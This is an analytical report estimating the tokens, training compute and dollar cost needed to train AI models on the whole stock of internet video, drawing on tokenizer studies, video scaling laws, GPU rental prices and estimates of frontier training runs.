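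Video with more motion also takes more tokens. Lee and colleagues found that the number of tokens KATok used was closely related to how much a clip changed over time (a correlation of 0.87), and less closely to how complicated each frame was (0.62). The shaky camerawork common in internet video therefore raises the token count, because it changes nearly the whole picture from one frame to the next. Adaptive tokenizers compress static footage best, but developers filter that footage out.

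Higher resolution adds fewer tokens than the fixed-grid formula predicts. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width, height and number of frames, the clips had eight times as many pixels but needed only 4.2 times as many tokens.

Using fewer tokens can make each one harder to predict, even when detail survives. Henighan and colleagues encoded the same 64×64 images as either 1,024 or 256 tokens and estimated how much uncertainty would remain even for an unlimited model. The estimate was 3.07 nats per token for the longer version and 3.99 for the shorter one (a nat is about 1.4 bits), an increase of about 30%, although the shorter version also used a larger codebook. If less predictable tokens require a larger model, compute falls by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens does.

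KATok uses fewer tokens partly because each token is larger, containing 64 numbers compared with 8 in the OmniTokenizer version that Lee and colleagues tested. Before any merging, KATok uses 93% fewer tokens but only about 43% fewer numbers.

Video can probably be compressed further across frames. Henighan and colleagues used the same 256-token encoding for video as for still images, and estimated a minimum uncertainty of 1.01 nats per token for video, about a quarter of the figure for stills. The comparison is loose because the videos and images came from different collections, but it suggests that most of a typical frame is predictable from the frames before it.

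### Understanding video and generating it

A model that only needs to understand video can ignore the texture of a wall or the exact shape of a cloud. A model that generates video has to produce every pixel, so its tokens normally contain more detail. This is the main reason Gemini can use 70 tokens per second while the formula gives 768 for small video.

The two kinds of token may be becoming more alike, because the most accurate tokens are not always the best ones for generation. Yu and colleagues built DeltaRAE on an existing network that recognizes the content of images, and compared it with a version that lacked this network but used the same number of tokens. That version reconstructed one-minute videos more accurately, with a PSNR of 23.3 dB against 19.8 dB for DeltaRAE. But a generator trained on its tokens collapsed within 15 seconds in most videos, while one trained on DeltaRAE's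 tokens stayed coherent for the full minute in all 455 tests.

Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off. When they removed the parts of training that made KATok's tokens easier to generate, PSNR rose from 30.9 to 31.3 dB, but the FVD of newly generated videos worsened from 101 to 161.

*TrackTok* (Pham, Wewer and colleagues, 2026) goes further in compressing video by content. Its tokenizer starts from a video-understanding network and groups similar features, so that a token tends to follow an object as it moves. With 128 tokens per 16-frame clip, it loses some fine detail but supports generation about as well as an earlier tokenizer, LARP, does with 1,024. At 24 frames per second, that is 192 tokens per second, fewer than in the base case. However, the test clips were only 128×128 pixels and covered a narrow set of human activities, so the result is far from proving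 that 192 tokens per second are enough for the whole internet.

What the tokens represent can matter more than their number. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict nine turns of a Rubik's Cube with only three faces visible. A model with a billion parameters, working from video tokens, got every visible sticker right in 83.7% of the frames they checked, after about 2.7e20 FLOP of training. A model with about 2.8 million parameters, working directly from the sticker colors, was right 94% of the time after 20 turns and needed about 7e17 FLOP, roughly 400 times less. Ordinary video has no such simple description, but tokens that capture objects and their positions might provide part of the benefit.

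For the base-case stock of 8.8 trillion seconds, the choice of rate has these consequences:

| Method | Tokens per second | Tokens for the full stock |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central guess | 22 | 1.9e14 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 70 | 6.2e14 |
| Base case | 258 | 2.3e15 |
| DeltaRAE, one-minute videos at 224×224 | 326 | 2.9e15 |
| Fixed grid, 256×256 | 768 | 6.8e15 |
| Fixed grid, 1280×720 | 10,800 | 9.5e16 |

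A developer could process some video at a higher rate than the rest. Processing 99% of the video at 70 tokens per second and the most useful 1% at 10,800 would average about 177 tokens per second, well below the base case. That 1% would account for about 60% of the tokens.

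## How much compute the tokens require

Training once on all internet video, at 258 tokens per second of video, takes about 1.4e27 FLOP if the model has 100 billion active parameters. That is roughly three times the compute of a frontier run in mid-2025. If the developer enlarges the model to suit that much data, training takes about 1.5e30 FLOP, or about 3,000 times the compute of the same frontier run. Research on video models doesn't settle which size makes sense, though most of it suggests a size in between.

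### Two costing rules

Under the fixed-size rule, the model stays the same size however much video it trains on. With 100 billion active parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has, the rule is:

**compute = 6 × 100 billion × tokens = 6e11 × tokens**

Under the compute-optimal rule, the model grows with its data. The rule comes from a 2022 study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues, nicknamed Chinchilla, which looked for the model size that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. (Loss is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are.) The usual rule of thumb, as Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, describe it, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. The model therefore has one parameter for every 20 tokens:

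**compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²**

| Video and token rate | Tokens | Compute, fixed-size rule | Compute, compute-optimal rule | Model size, compute-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 22 per second | 1.9e14 | 1.2e26 | 1.1e28 | 9.7 trillion |
| 10%, 258 per second | 2.3e14 | 1.4e26 | 1.6e28 | 11 trillion |
| All, 258 per second | 2.3e15 | 1.4e27 | 1.6e30 | 114 trillion |
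| All, 10,800 per second | 9.5e16 | 5.7e28 | 2.7e33 | 4.8 quadrillion |

(The third row is closer to 1.55e30 before rounding.)

Doubling the video doubles the compute under the fixed-size rule. Under the compute-optimal rule it quadruples the compute, because the model doubles in size too. The two rules give the same compute at 2 trillion tokens, which is 2.2 million hours of video at 258 tokens per second, or about 0.09% of the base-case stock. That is around the size of the training sets developers use today, so the choice of rule hardly matters yet. For the full stock, the compute-optimal rule requires about 1,100 times as much compute as the fixed-size rule, a gap equal to about five years of growth in frontier training runs at fourfold per year.

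### More video or a bigger model

The weakness of the fixed-size rule is that a model of fixed size eventually stops learning much from extra data. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained more than 200 models on dashcam footage, with between 1.6 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Longer training was the quickest way to improve a given model, but each model's loss eventually levelled off, at a lower value for larger models. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model, which reached a loss of 0.078 after about two passes over the footage. The 1.1-billion-parameter model would have needed more than ten times as much training to get close to that loss.

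A similar comparison is possible for internet video, using a formula from Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*. They trained 30 models on low-resolution video and fitted the loss as:

**loss = 0.124 + 8.07 ÷ parameters^0.330 + 145.2 ÷ tokens^0.394**

The first term is error that no model can remove, the second falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the data grows. Suppose a developer has used 1.4e26 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10% of internet video, and can now use ten times as much compute. Training the same model on all the video would lower the loss by about 0.0002. Training a model ten times as large on the original 10% would lower it by about 0.001, five times as much.

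That calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments it is based on, which used less than 1e21 FLOP each. But it suggests that a developer with enough compute to train a 100-billion-parameter model on all the video would usually prefer to train a larger model on less video.

This argument has a limit, because a larger model also needs more compute every time someone uses it. Language model developers often train a smaller model on far more tokens than the compute-optimal rule recommends. Mellum 2, the small model for programmers, was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a model trained on all internet video would have about 535 billion active parameters and take 7e27 FLOP to train. The fixed-size rule is more extreme, since it would use almost 23,000 tokens per parameter for the full stock at 258 tokens per second of video.

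Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* that making a model somewhat smaller than the optimum barely raises the loss. The optimum can also be quite small when compute is scarce. Guo and colleagues used about 8.6e18 FLOP for each of their Rubik's Cube models, and the one with 70 million parameters got 44.6% of frames right, compared with 0.3% for the one with a billion.

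### What studies of video models found

Researchers estimate the best model size for a compute budget by training models of different sizes with that amount of compute and finding which has the lowest loss. They repeat this at several budgets and fit a power law, in which the best size grows as compute raised to some exponent. The number of tokens grows with its own exponent, and the two exponents add up to about 1. If both are 0.5, then with 100 times the compute, the model and the data should each be ten times larger. The 0.3 × tokens² formula assumes that both exponents are 0.5.

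In 2020, Henighan and colleagues made an early estimate of how the best model size for video grows with compute. They trained next-token models on about 700,000 web clips, which averaged half a second and totalled only 100 hours. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.71, close to the 0.73 then accepted for text. Later studies put the text exponent near 0.5. Poor tuning may partly explain the higher early figure. Yin and colleagues found that researchers overestimate the best model size if they don't adjust the batch size and learning rate for each model.

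Most newer studies use diffusion, in which the model learns to remove noise from the video. Yin and colleagues tuned their settings carefully and fitted results from training budgets of 3e17 to 6e18 FLOP. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.41. They then trained a model with 0.72 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, using 5.85e20 FLOP, and its loss was within 0.15% of their prediction.

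*HunyuanVideo* (2024) reports a developer's own fit, with exponents of 0.36 for size and 0.63 for tokens. The developer used it to set the size of a real video generator at 13 billion parameters. But each experiment started from a model already trained on images, which could have affected the result.

Tong and colleagues found almost the same values, 0.37 for size and 0.63 for tokens, in models trained on text and pictures together. For text, the exponents were 0.47 and 0.53. If both trends continued from a billion parameters to 100 billion, the ratio of the best amount of visual data to the best amount of text would grow 14-fold. They measured the visual loss on captioned still images, so the result may not carry over to video. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) also describes a modest shift toward more tokens and smaller models as the share of non-text data rises.

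Ge and colleagues are the exception, because three ways of analyzing their video experiments gave exponents of 0.54 to 0.56 for model size, meaning that more of any additional compute should go to the model than to data. Their exponents for still images were close to 0.5. They suggest that a video model needs more capacity because it has to track the movement of objects and the camera as well as appearance.

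*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) also found that loss follows a power law, in experiments using 1e17 to 6e18 FLOP. The experiments were on text-to-image generation, so they support the method more than any particular figure for video.

Extending each fit to 2.3e15 tokens gives very different answers:

| Study | Training data | Size exponent | Compute for all video at 258 tokens per second |
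|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Tiny web clips | 0.71 | About 1e36 |
| *HunyuanVideo* | Video, after training on images | 0.36 | 1.6e28 |
| Yin and colleagues | Short video clips | 0.41 | 8e27 |
| Tong and colleagues | Captioned still images and text | 0.37 | No estimate |
| Ge and colleagues | Low-resolution video | 0.54 | 2.7e30 |

The estimates in the last column are too uncertain to treat as forecasts. The newer fits extrapolate from experiments at least a million times smaller than the runs in question, so a small error in the exponent becomes a very large error in the compute estimate. Yin and colleagues fitted their data a second way and got an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.41, which alone almost doubles the compute. Ge and colleagues give an 80% interval of 0.47 to 0.80 for one of their video estimates.

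The studies agree much better at the scales they tested. Yin and colleagues' largest test used 195 tokens per parameter. Ge and colleagues' formula gives about 80 for a model with a billion active parameters. The HunyuanVideo fit gives about 70 for 13 billion parameters, assuming its units are 1e15 FLOP for compute and billions for both parameters and tokens.

All of these ratios are well above 20, so the compute-optimal rule for text probably overestimates the compute that video diffusion needs. At 100 tokens per parameter, training on the full stock would take 3e29 FLOP, a fifth of the figure in the first table. *VideoFlexTok* (2026), however, describes a series of next-token video models sized on the assumption that the text rule holds, plus one model trained on four times as much data in case it doesn't.

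### The best ratio depends on the tokenizer

A rule stated in tokens per parameter has another problem for video, because the amount of footage in a token varies widely. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested the effect of token size in text by training 988 language models whose tokens averaged from 1 to 12 bytes. They found that the best model size depended on the number of bytes rather than tokens. At one compute budget, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter regardless of token length.

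If video works the same way, the best model for a given collection of footage is about the same size at any token rate, so compute would grow in proportion to the rate rather than to its square. For example, the compute-optimal rule recommends a 114-trillion-parameter model at 258 tokens per second. Training that model on the full stock at 22 tokens per second would take 1.3e29 FLOP, about 12 times the table's figure for that rate. At 10,800 tokens per second, it would take 6.5e31 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the table's figure.

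The analogy with text is imperfect because text tokens preserve every byte, while a video tokenizer that uses 22 tokens per second discards most of the picture, leaving a model less to learn from. Still, the compute-optimal column probably exaggerates how much compute a developer saves by compressing video more.

Some evidence suggests that compression also changes how fast the best model size grows with compute. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) reports a higher exponent for model size when each image was encoded as 540 tokens rather than 256. A small test with text found an exponent of 0.66 for single characters and 0.44 for ordinary tokens. But Limisiewicz and colleagues tested many more models and found exponents close to 0.5 throughout, so this effect is less certain.

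### Next-token prediction and diffusion

The text rule came from next-token models, and diffusion models seem to need more data for their size. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that, for the same compute, a diffusion language model should train on 2 to 5 times as many tokens as a next-token model. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) finds that the best diffusion model has 3.4 times fewer parameters than the best next-token model.

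With compute held constant, a model with 3.4 times fewer parameters can train on 3.4 times more tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters rises by a factor of almost 12. That would raise the text rule's ratio of 20 to about 230, not far from the 195 in Yin and colleagues' test. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the high ratios in video studies come partly from diffusion rather than from video itself. For a developer who trained on video by next-token prediction, the ratio might be closer to 20.

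*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), by contrast, finds that the best model size grows faster with compute for diffusion models than for next-token models, which would eventually favor larger models and less data.

The order in which a model generates frames can also matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues compared two diffusion models, each with about 97 million parameters, trained on the same million videos of a cube puzzle. The model that generated one compressed frame at a time, in order, got 37% of the cube's positions right, while the one that generated the whole clip at once got less than 1%. A cube puzzle suits step-by-step prediction unusually well, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary footage.

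### Masked prediction

Training V-JEPA 2, the model from Assran and colleagues that predicts descriptions of hidden blocks, takes a different number of FLOP per parameter per token from the standard 6. One network, the student, processes only the visible blocks. A second, the teacher, processes the whole clip to produce the descriptions that the student must predict. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student and has no backward pass, so it uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the student processed a quarter of the tokens, for example, the two networks together would use about 3.5 FLOP per parameter for each token in the clip, plus a little for the small network that makes the predictions.

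*Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) reduced the compute further with a method called SALT, which first trains a small teacher model to fill in missing pixels, then freezes it and uses it to train a larger student. In the fairest comparison, both methods trained a 600-million-parameter model on the same 3.6 million videos. SALT used 1.5e21 FLOP and V-JEPA 2's method used 2.6e21, assuming the published totals are in units of 1e21. SALT was also more accurate on a test of recognizing motion, at 75.4% against 73.4%.

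For models with a billion parameters, the totals were 1.9e21 and 5.3e21 FLOP, a saving of almost two-thirds. But the V-JEPA 2 model had trained on a different and larger collection, so a saving of about 40% is better supported. Either saving would move the crossover date by less than a year under the fixed-size rule.

These savings apply only to models that recognize and anticipate what happens in a video, which can't generate one without further training.

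### What else the simple rule leaves out

Yin and colleagues give a formula for the compute per token, including attention, in their type of model: ¾ × parameters × (7 + clip length ÷ model width), with clip length in tokens. For a model with a width of 8,000, attention adds about 28% to the compute for a one-minute clip at 258 tokens per second. At 10,800 tokens per second, it nearly doubles the compute for a five-second clip and makes it more than 12 times higher for a one-minute clip. The estimate in the high-definition row of the first table is therefore too low unless the developer limits attention.

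Diffusion models usually use more compute for attention because each token attends to the tokens before and after it, while in a next-token model each token attends only to earlier ones. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that attention takes 10.2% of training compute for a masked diffusion model with 2.1 billion parameters, compared with 5.4% for a next-token model. Those shares are for text sequences of 2,048 tokens, and they fall as models get wider. Ge and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in their model with a type whose compute grows only in proportion to clip length. At 255,000 tokens, the model ran about twice as fast as a version with ordinary attention in those layers.

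**The tokenizer.** Scaling studies normally use a finished tokenizer and don't count its compute. This omission is probably small for a very large model. Suppose the tokenizer has a billion parameters and processes four patches for every token that reaches the main model. At 2 FLOP per parameter per patch, it adds 8e9 FLOP per token, or just over 1% of the 6e11 that a model with 100 billion active parameters uses. Tokenizers built from convolutions, which apply the same few parameters at every position in the picture, can use much more compute than their size implies. Tokenizer compute matters most when the main model is small.

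*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the number of unique tokens from the number of passes over them. Compute depends on the product of the two, so four passes over all the video would take four times the compute of one pass under the fixed-size rule. If the developer counted every repeated token as new data and enlarged the model in proportion, compute would rise 16-fold.

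Besnier and colleagues tested how far repetition can replace new footage. They kept total training constant for a 135-million-parameter model and cut the dashcam footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so the model saw each clip close to 200 times. The loss rose only from 0.094 to 0.098. They describe this much repetition as harmless, which is a bit generous, since the increase is about 70% of the improvement they got from doubling the model's size. Dashcam footage is also unusually repetitive. Even so, a developer could plausibly train several times on the best 10% of internet video and ignore the rest.

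**Sparse models.** A sparse model usually learns more than an ordinary one with the same number of active parameters. Ge and colleagues compared their sparse model, which has 11 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, with an ordinary video model with 2 billion parameters. The ordinary model needed 4.3e20 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and the sparse model needed 6.3e19, about a seventh as much. Sparsity explains only part of this difference, because a non-sparse version of their design needed 2.6e20 FLOP and the full version had other improvements.

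This means a developer could get the same quality with fewer active parameters, though processing all the video with 100 billion would take just as much compute. Tong and colleagues found that sparse models also bring the best ratios for pictures and text closer together, which would help a developer who wants to train one model on both.

### Compute used for video so far

Published video models are tiny by the standards of frontier runs:

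| Model | Active parameters | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cube model, Guo and colleagues | 1 billion | 2.7e20 |
| Largest test, Yin and colleagues | 0.72 billion | 5.9e20 |
| Raw-video model, Hwang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 6.6e20 |
| Driving model, Besnier and colleagues | 9 billion | 1.7e21 |
| V-JEPA 2, as listed by Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 5.3e21 |
| Final model, Ge and colleagues | 2 billion | 2e22 |
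| Video generator, *HunyuanVideo* | 13 billion | 7e22 |

The last two figures are rough. Ge and colleagues used about 600 H100-days, including training on images, which comes to 2e22 FLOP at 40% of the chip's peak speed. The HunyuanVideo figure is estimated from its scaling fit for a model of that size and covers only the first stage of video training. That figure is about one seven-thousandth of the compute for a frontier run in mid-2025.

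Meta's Movie Gen was probably much larger. Yin and colleagues report that it had 30 billion parameters and was trained on 6,144 H100s. Running that many chips for a month at the same 40% utilization would provide about 6e24 FLOP, or just over 1% of the mid-2025 run.

The driving model provides a check on the first table because its compute is calculated by counting the model's operations, without relying on a token rate. It used about 1.4e14 FLOP for each 2.5-second clip, at 320×416 pixels and nine frames per second. One pass over all internet video with the same recipe would take about 5e26 FLOP, as much as an entire frontier training run in mid-2025, even though the model has only 9 billion parameters.

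## What training compute costs and how fast the price falls

Renting enough chips to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on all internet video would cost about $2.9 billion at late-2026 prices. A developer with a five-year contract might pay half of that or less. Training the far larger compute-optimal model would cost about $3 trillion at the same rental price. If cheaper chips were the only improvement, it would still cost more than $600 billion in 2030.

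### From FLOP to dollars

An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That is its peak speed, and no training run sustains it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chip achieves. At 40% utilization:

**1e15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4e18 FLOP per hour**

Training on all the video would take 1.4e27 FLOP under the fixed-size rule. That is about 970 million H100-hours, or 111,000 H100s running for a year. At a round price of $2 per H100-hour, it would cost $1.9 billion.

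Two dollars an hour is now too low for a short rental. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for an H100 in late November, which raises the bill to $2.9 billion. Compute-optimal training on a tenth of the video would take 1.6e28 FLOP, and the HunyuanVideo fit implies the same amount for all of it. At $2.95 an hour, a run of that size would take about 11 billion chip-hours and cost $33 billion.

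Utilization matters about as much as the rental price. At $2.95 an hour, the smaller run costs $3.8 billion at 30% utilization and $2.3 billion at 50%.

### What an hour of H100 time costs

The price of an H100-hour depends on the provider and on whether it is measured by advertised prices or actual transactions. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. In the same month, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53 and an index of actual transactions at $2.74.

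The transaction index is a better guide for a large buyer. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that most rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and that posted prices often lag behind contract prices.

The $2.95 figure is close to the transaction index, but it comes from a noisy set of prices. In the same week, the H200 cost $6.88 an hour, up almost 15% from the week before. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so a price more than twice as high is hard to explain.

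Rents have not fallen steadily either. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for one-year H100 contracts:

- **First half of 2023:** $2.70 to $3.40 an hour
- **October 2025:** $1.45 to $1.95
- **April 2026:** $2.10 to $2.70

Measured at the midpoint of each range, the price fell by 44% and then recovered about half of the loss in six months. SemiAnalysis attributed the rebound to demand from AI agents and from image and video generators, and to a memory shortage that made new servers more expensive. The price may have fallen again since then. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

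The price of using a finished model is a poor guide to what training compute costs or how fast its price falls. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that chip rents rose during the year while token prices plunged. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic caused the drop in token prices.

### Renting, long contracts and owning

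According to SemiAnalysis, the companies that train frontier models dominate the market for contracts of four to five years, which are much cheaper per hour. These companies don't usually rent by the month. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers pay about $40 million per year for a megawatt of AI data center on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million per year on five-year contracts.

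Comparing those prices with the H100 rents requires a rough conversion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power. If a gigawatt supports 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the short contracts cost about $3.04 per H100-hour, close to the $2.95 rental price, and the five-year contracts cost between $0.74 and $1.42.

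Owning the data center seems to cost about the same as the cheapest of those contracts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. Spread over five years, that is $0.76 per H100-hour, before electricity and staff.

| What the developer pays for | Per H100-hour | 1.4e27 FLOP | 1.6e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip alone, $26,000 over five years | $0.59 | $0.6 billion | $7 billion |
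| Whole data center, over five years | $0.76 | $0.7 billion | $8 billion |
| Five-year contract | $0.74–1.42 | $0.7–1.4 billion | $8–16 billion |
| One-year contract, April 2026 | $2.40 | $2.3 billion | $27 billion |
| Short rental, November 2026 | $2.95 | $2.9 billion | $33 billion |
| Amazon's list price, October 2026 | $5.97 | $5.8 billion | $66 billion |

All these figures assume 40% utilization, and the two ownership rows also assume the chips are in use for the full five years. The second and third rows are the least certain because they are based on sites and contracts with different chips.

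The gap between renting and owning was smaller a few years ago. In a 2024 analysis of training costs, Epoch AI found that estimates based on cloud rental were about twice as high as those based on energy and the depreciation of a developer's own hardware. Here the ratio is almost four, partly because rents have risen and partly because the $0.76 ownership figure leaves out electricity.

None of these figures is the full cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

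### How fast price-performance improves

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of AI chips buys, after inflation. Epoch AI previously estimated that it grew 37% a year, and *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a lower figure. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 49% a year since 2023. For this estimate, it divides the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more.

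Most of the growth came in one jump. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips after the H100. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, rose from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. At 2025 prices, the GB200 delivered about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 about 2.3 times as much.

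The trend is not very reliable because it is fitted to three years of data with one big jump. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the new figure of 49% is 36% to 66%, which includes the old figure of 37%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. I don't think the change from 37% to 49% is firm evidence that progress has sped up.

Other measures give different answers because they count different things:

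| Measure | Growth per year | Price used | Speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold since 2023 | 49% | Purchase of the chip only | Peak, adjusted for number format |
| Epoch AI, speed of AI hardware | 36% | None | Peak, 16-bit |
| H100 one-year contracts, early 2023 to April 2026 | About 8% | Rental, including the data center | One chip throughout |

The last row is my calculation from SemiAnalysis's price ranges, without adjusting for inflation. Its figure is so low partly because it covers a single chip and so excludes the improvement from each new generation. But renters don't seem to have gained much from the new generation so far. EconoTimes puts the rent of a B200, another Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour. That is 3.2 times the rent of an H100 for a little over twice the 16-bit speed, so 16-bit arithmetic is cheaper on the H100. SemiAnalysis also observed that H100s can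 offer the best value for training.

When chips are scarce, their owners can keep most of the benefit of better hardware instead of passing it on to renters. The 49% figure is therefore a better description of costs for companies that buy chips than for those that rent them.

The estimate also leaves out servers, networking, buildings and power. If those don't get cheaper as fast as chips do, the cost of a whole data center falls more slowly. The estimate uses manufacturers' listed chip speeds, so if developers use a smaller share of that speed on newer chips, the real gain is smaller than estimated.

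Google, which owns YouTube, may also have the cheapest compute for training on its videos. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v6e, a chip Google designed, delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300. This estimate is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so it applies to Google but not to outside customers, who would pay more.

### 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

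A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed but increases rounding errors. An estimate of how fast the price of compute falls can therefore depend heavily on the number of bits it assumes. Our World in Data charts a series for GPUs only, using launch prices and 32-bit speeds. A series like that would barely reflect the move to Blackwell, because in Epoch AI's hardware data, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra does 8e13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, only 19% more than the older H200's 6.7e13.

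For its 49% figure, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the precision in bits. A chip that does 1e15 operations per second in 16-bit gets the same score as one that does 2e15 in 8-bit. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore doesn't count as progress in price-performance, and a developer gets the speedup from the switch in addition to the 49%.

However, if a chip's highest score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, that score overstates the chip's performance for 16-bit training. This could explain some of the GB300's lead over the GB200.

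The dollar figures here assume 16-bit arithmetic. For video this is the cautious choice, since lower precision saves money only if the resulting model is as good. If 8-bit training worked at twice the speed, the $2.9 billion run would cost about $1.4 billion, and 4-bit training could halve that again. Actual savings would be smaller, because developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations in a more precise format.

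### What the same runs would cost in 2030

The table starts from the $2.95 rental price and assumes that renters receive the full improvement in price-performance for four years. Costs are in 2026 dollars.

| Compute | Late 2026 | Late 2030, at 37% a year | Late 2030, at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4e27 FLOP | $2.9 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1.6e28 FLOP | $33 billion | $9 billion | $7 billion |
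| 1.5e30 FLOP | $3.1 trillion | $870 billion | $620 billion |

Over four years, compute becomes 3.5 times cheaper if the amount a dollar buys grows 37% a year, and 4.9 times cheaper if it grows 49%. The difference between these rates affects the cost less than whether the developer rents by the month or signs a five-year contract. If rents kept falling only 8% a year, as H100 contract rents have since early 2023, the smallest run would still cost about $2.1 billion.

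The improvement is useful for the 1.4e27 FLOP run but not decisive, since several companies could already afford it. It is far too little for the 1.5e30 FLOP run. At 49% a year, that run would take about 17 years to fall to $2.9 billion, which is what the smallest run costs today. At 37%, it would take 22 years.

The base case assumes that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fourfold a year, or 256-fold over the same four years. Cheaper chips contribute a factor of at most about 1.5 a year, and the rest has to come mainly from higher spending. The fourfold figure already includes the falling price of compute, so a forecast that starts from the size of frontier runs should not count the price decline again.

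## How large frontier training runs are and how fast they grow

On the base-case trend, a frontier run in December 2026 uses about 3.6e27 FLOP. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 are closer to 1e27, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 1e26. Training runs have probably grown more slowly since mid-2025 than the base case assumes. The leading developers have enough chips to catch up with the trend, but they need most of them for other work.

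### Grok 4 and the estimates since

The base case starts from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5e26 FLOP. Figures for later models are less reliable because developers rarely disclose them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025, so the recent part of any growth trend is mostly extrapolation.

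One larger estimate comes from a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter puts Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model nicknamed Spud at about 1e27 FLOP each, working from the hardware the companies had:

1. In late 2025, each company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of data centers. Suppose one training run got 300 megawatts.
2. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, which together can do 4e20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers.
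3. Three months at 40% utilization gives about 1.3e27 FLOP.

The base case reaches 1e27 FLOP at the start of 2026, so these models would be on trend. But the 300 megawatts and the 8-bit arithmetic are both guesses. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same H100s would do only about 6e26 FLOP in three months.

### Anthropic's figure of 1e26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a similar chart two weeks earlier. Both charts show the loss on text before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

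Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, posted the compute figure on X at almost the same time. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, he wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 1e26 FLOP, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

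That is less than a fifth of the Grok 4 estimate, but it applies only to "most" released models. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates training compute on LessWrong, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Kaplan's chart also includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November one is well ahead of anything Anthropic has released.

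Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models, the next size down, took about 3e26 FLOP. The new figure led him to cut both his estimate of their size and his estimate of how much data they trained on:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Implied training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3e26 |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7e25 |

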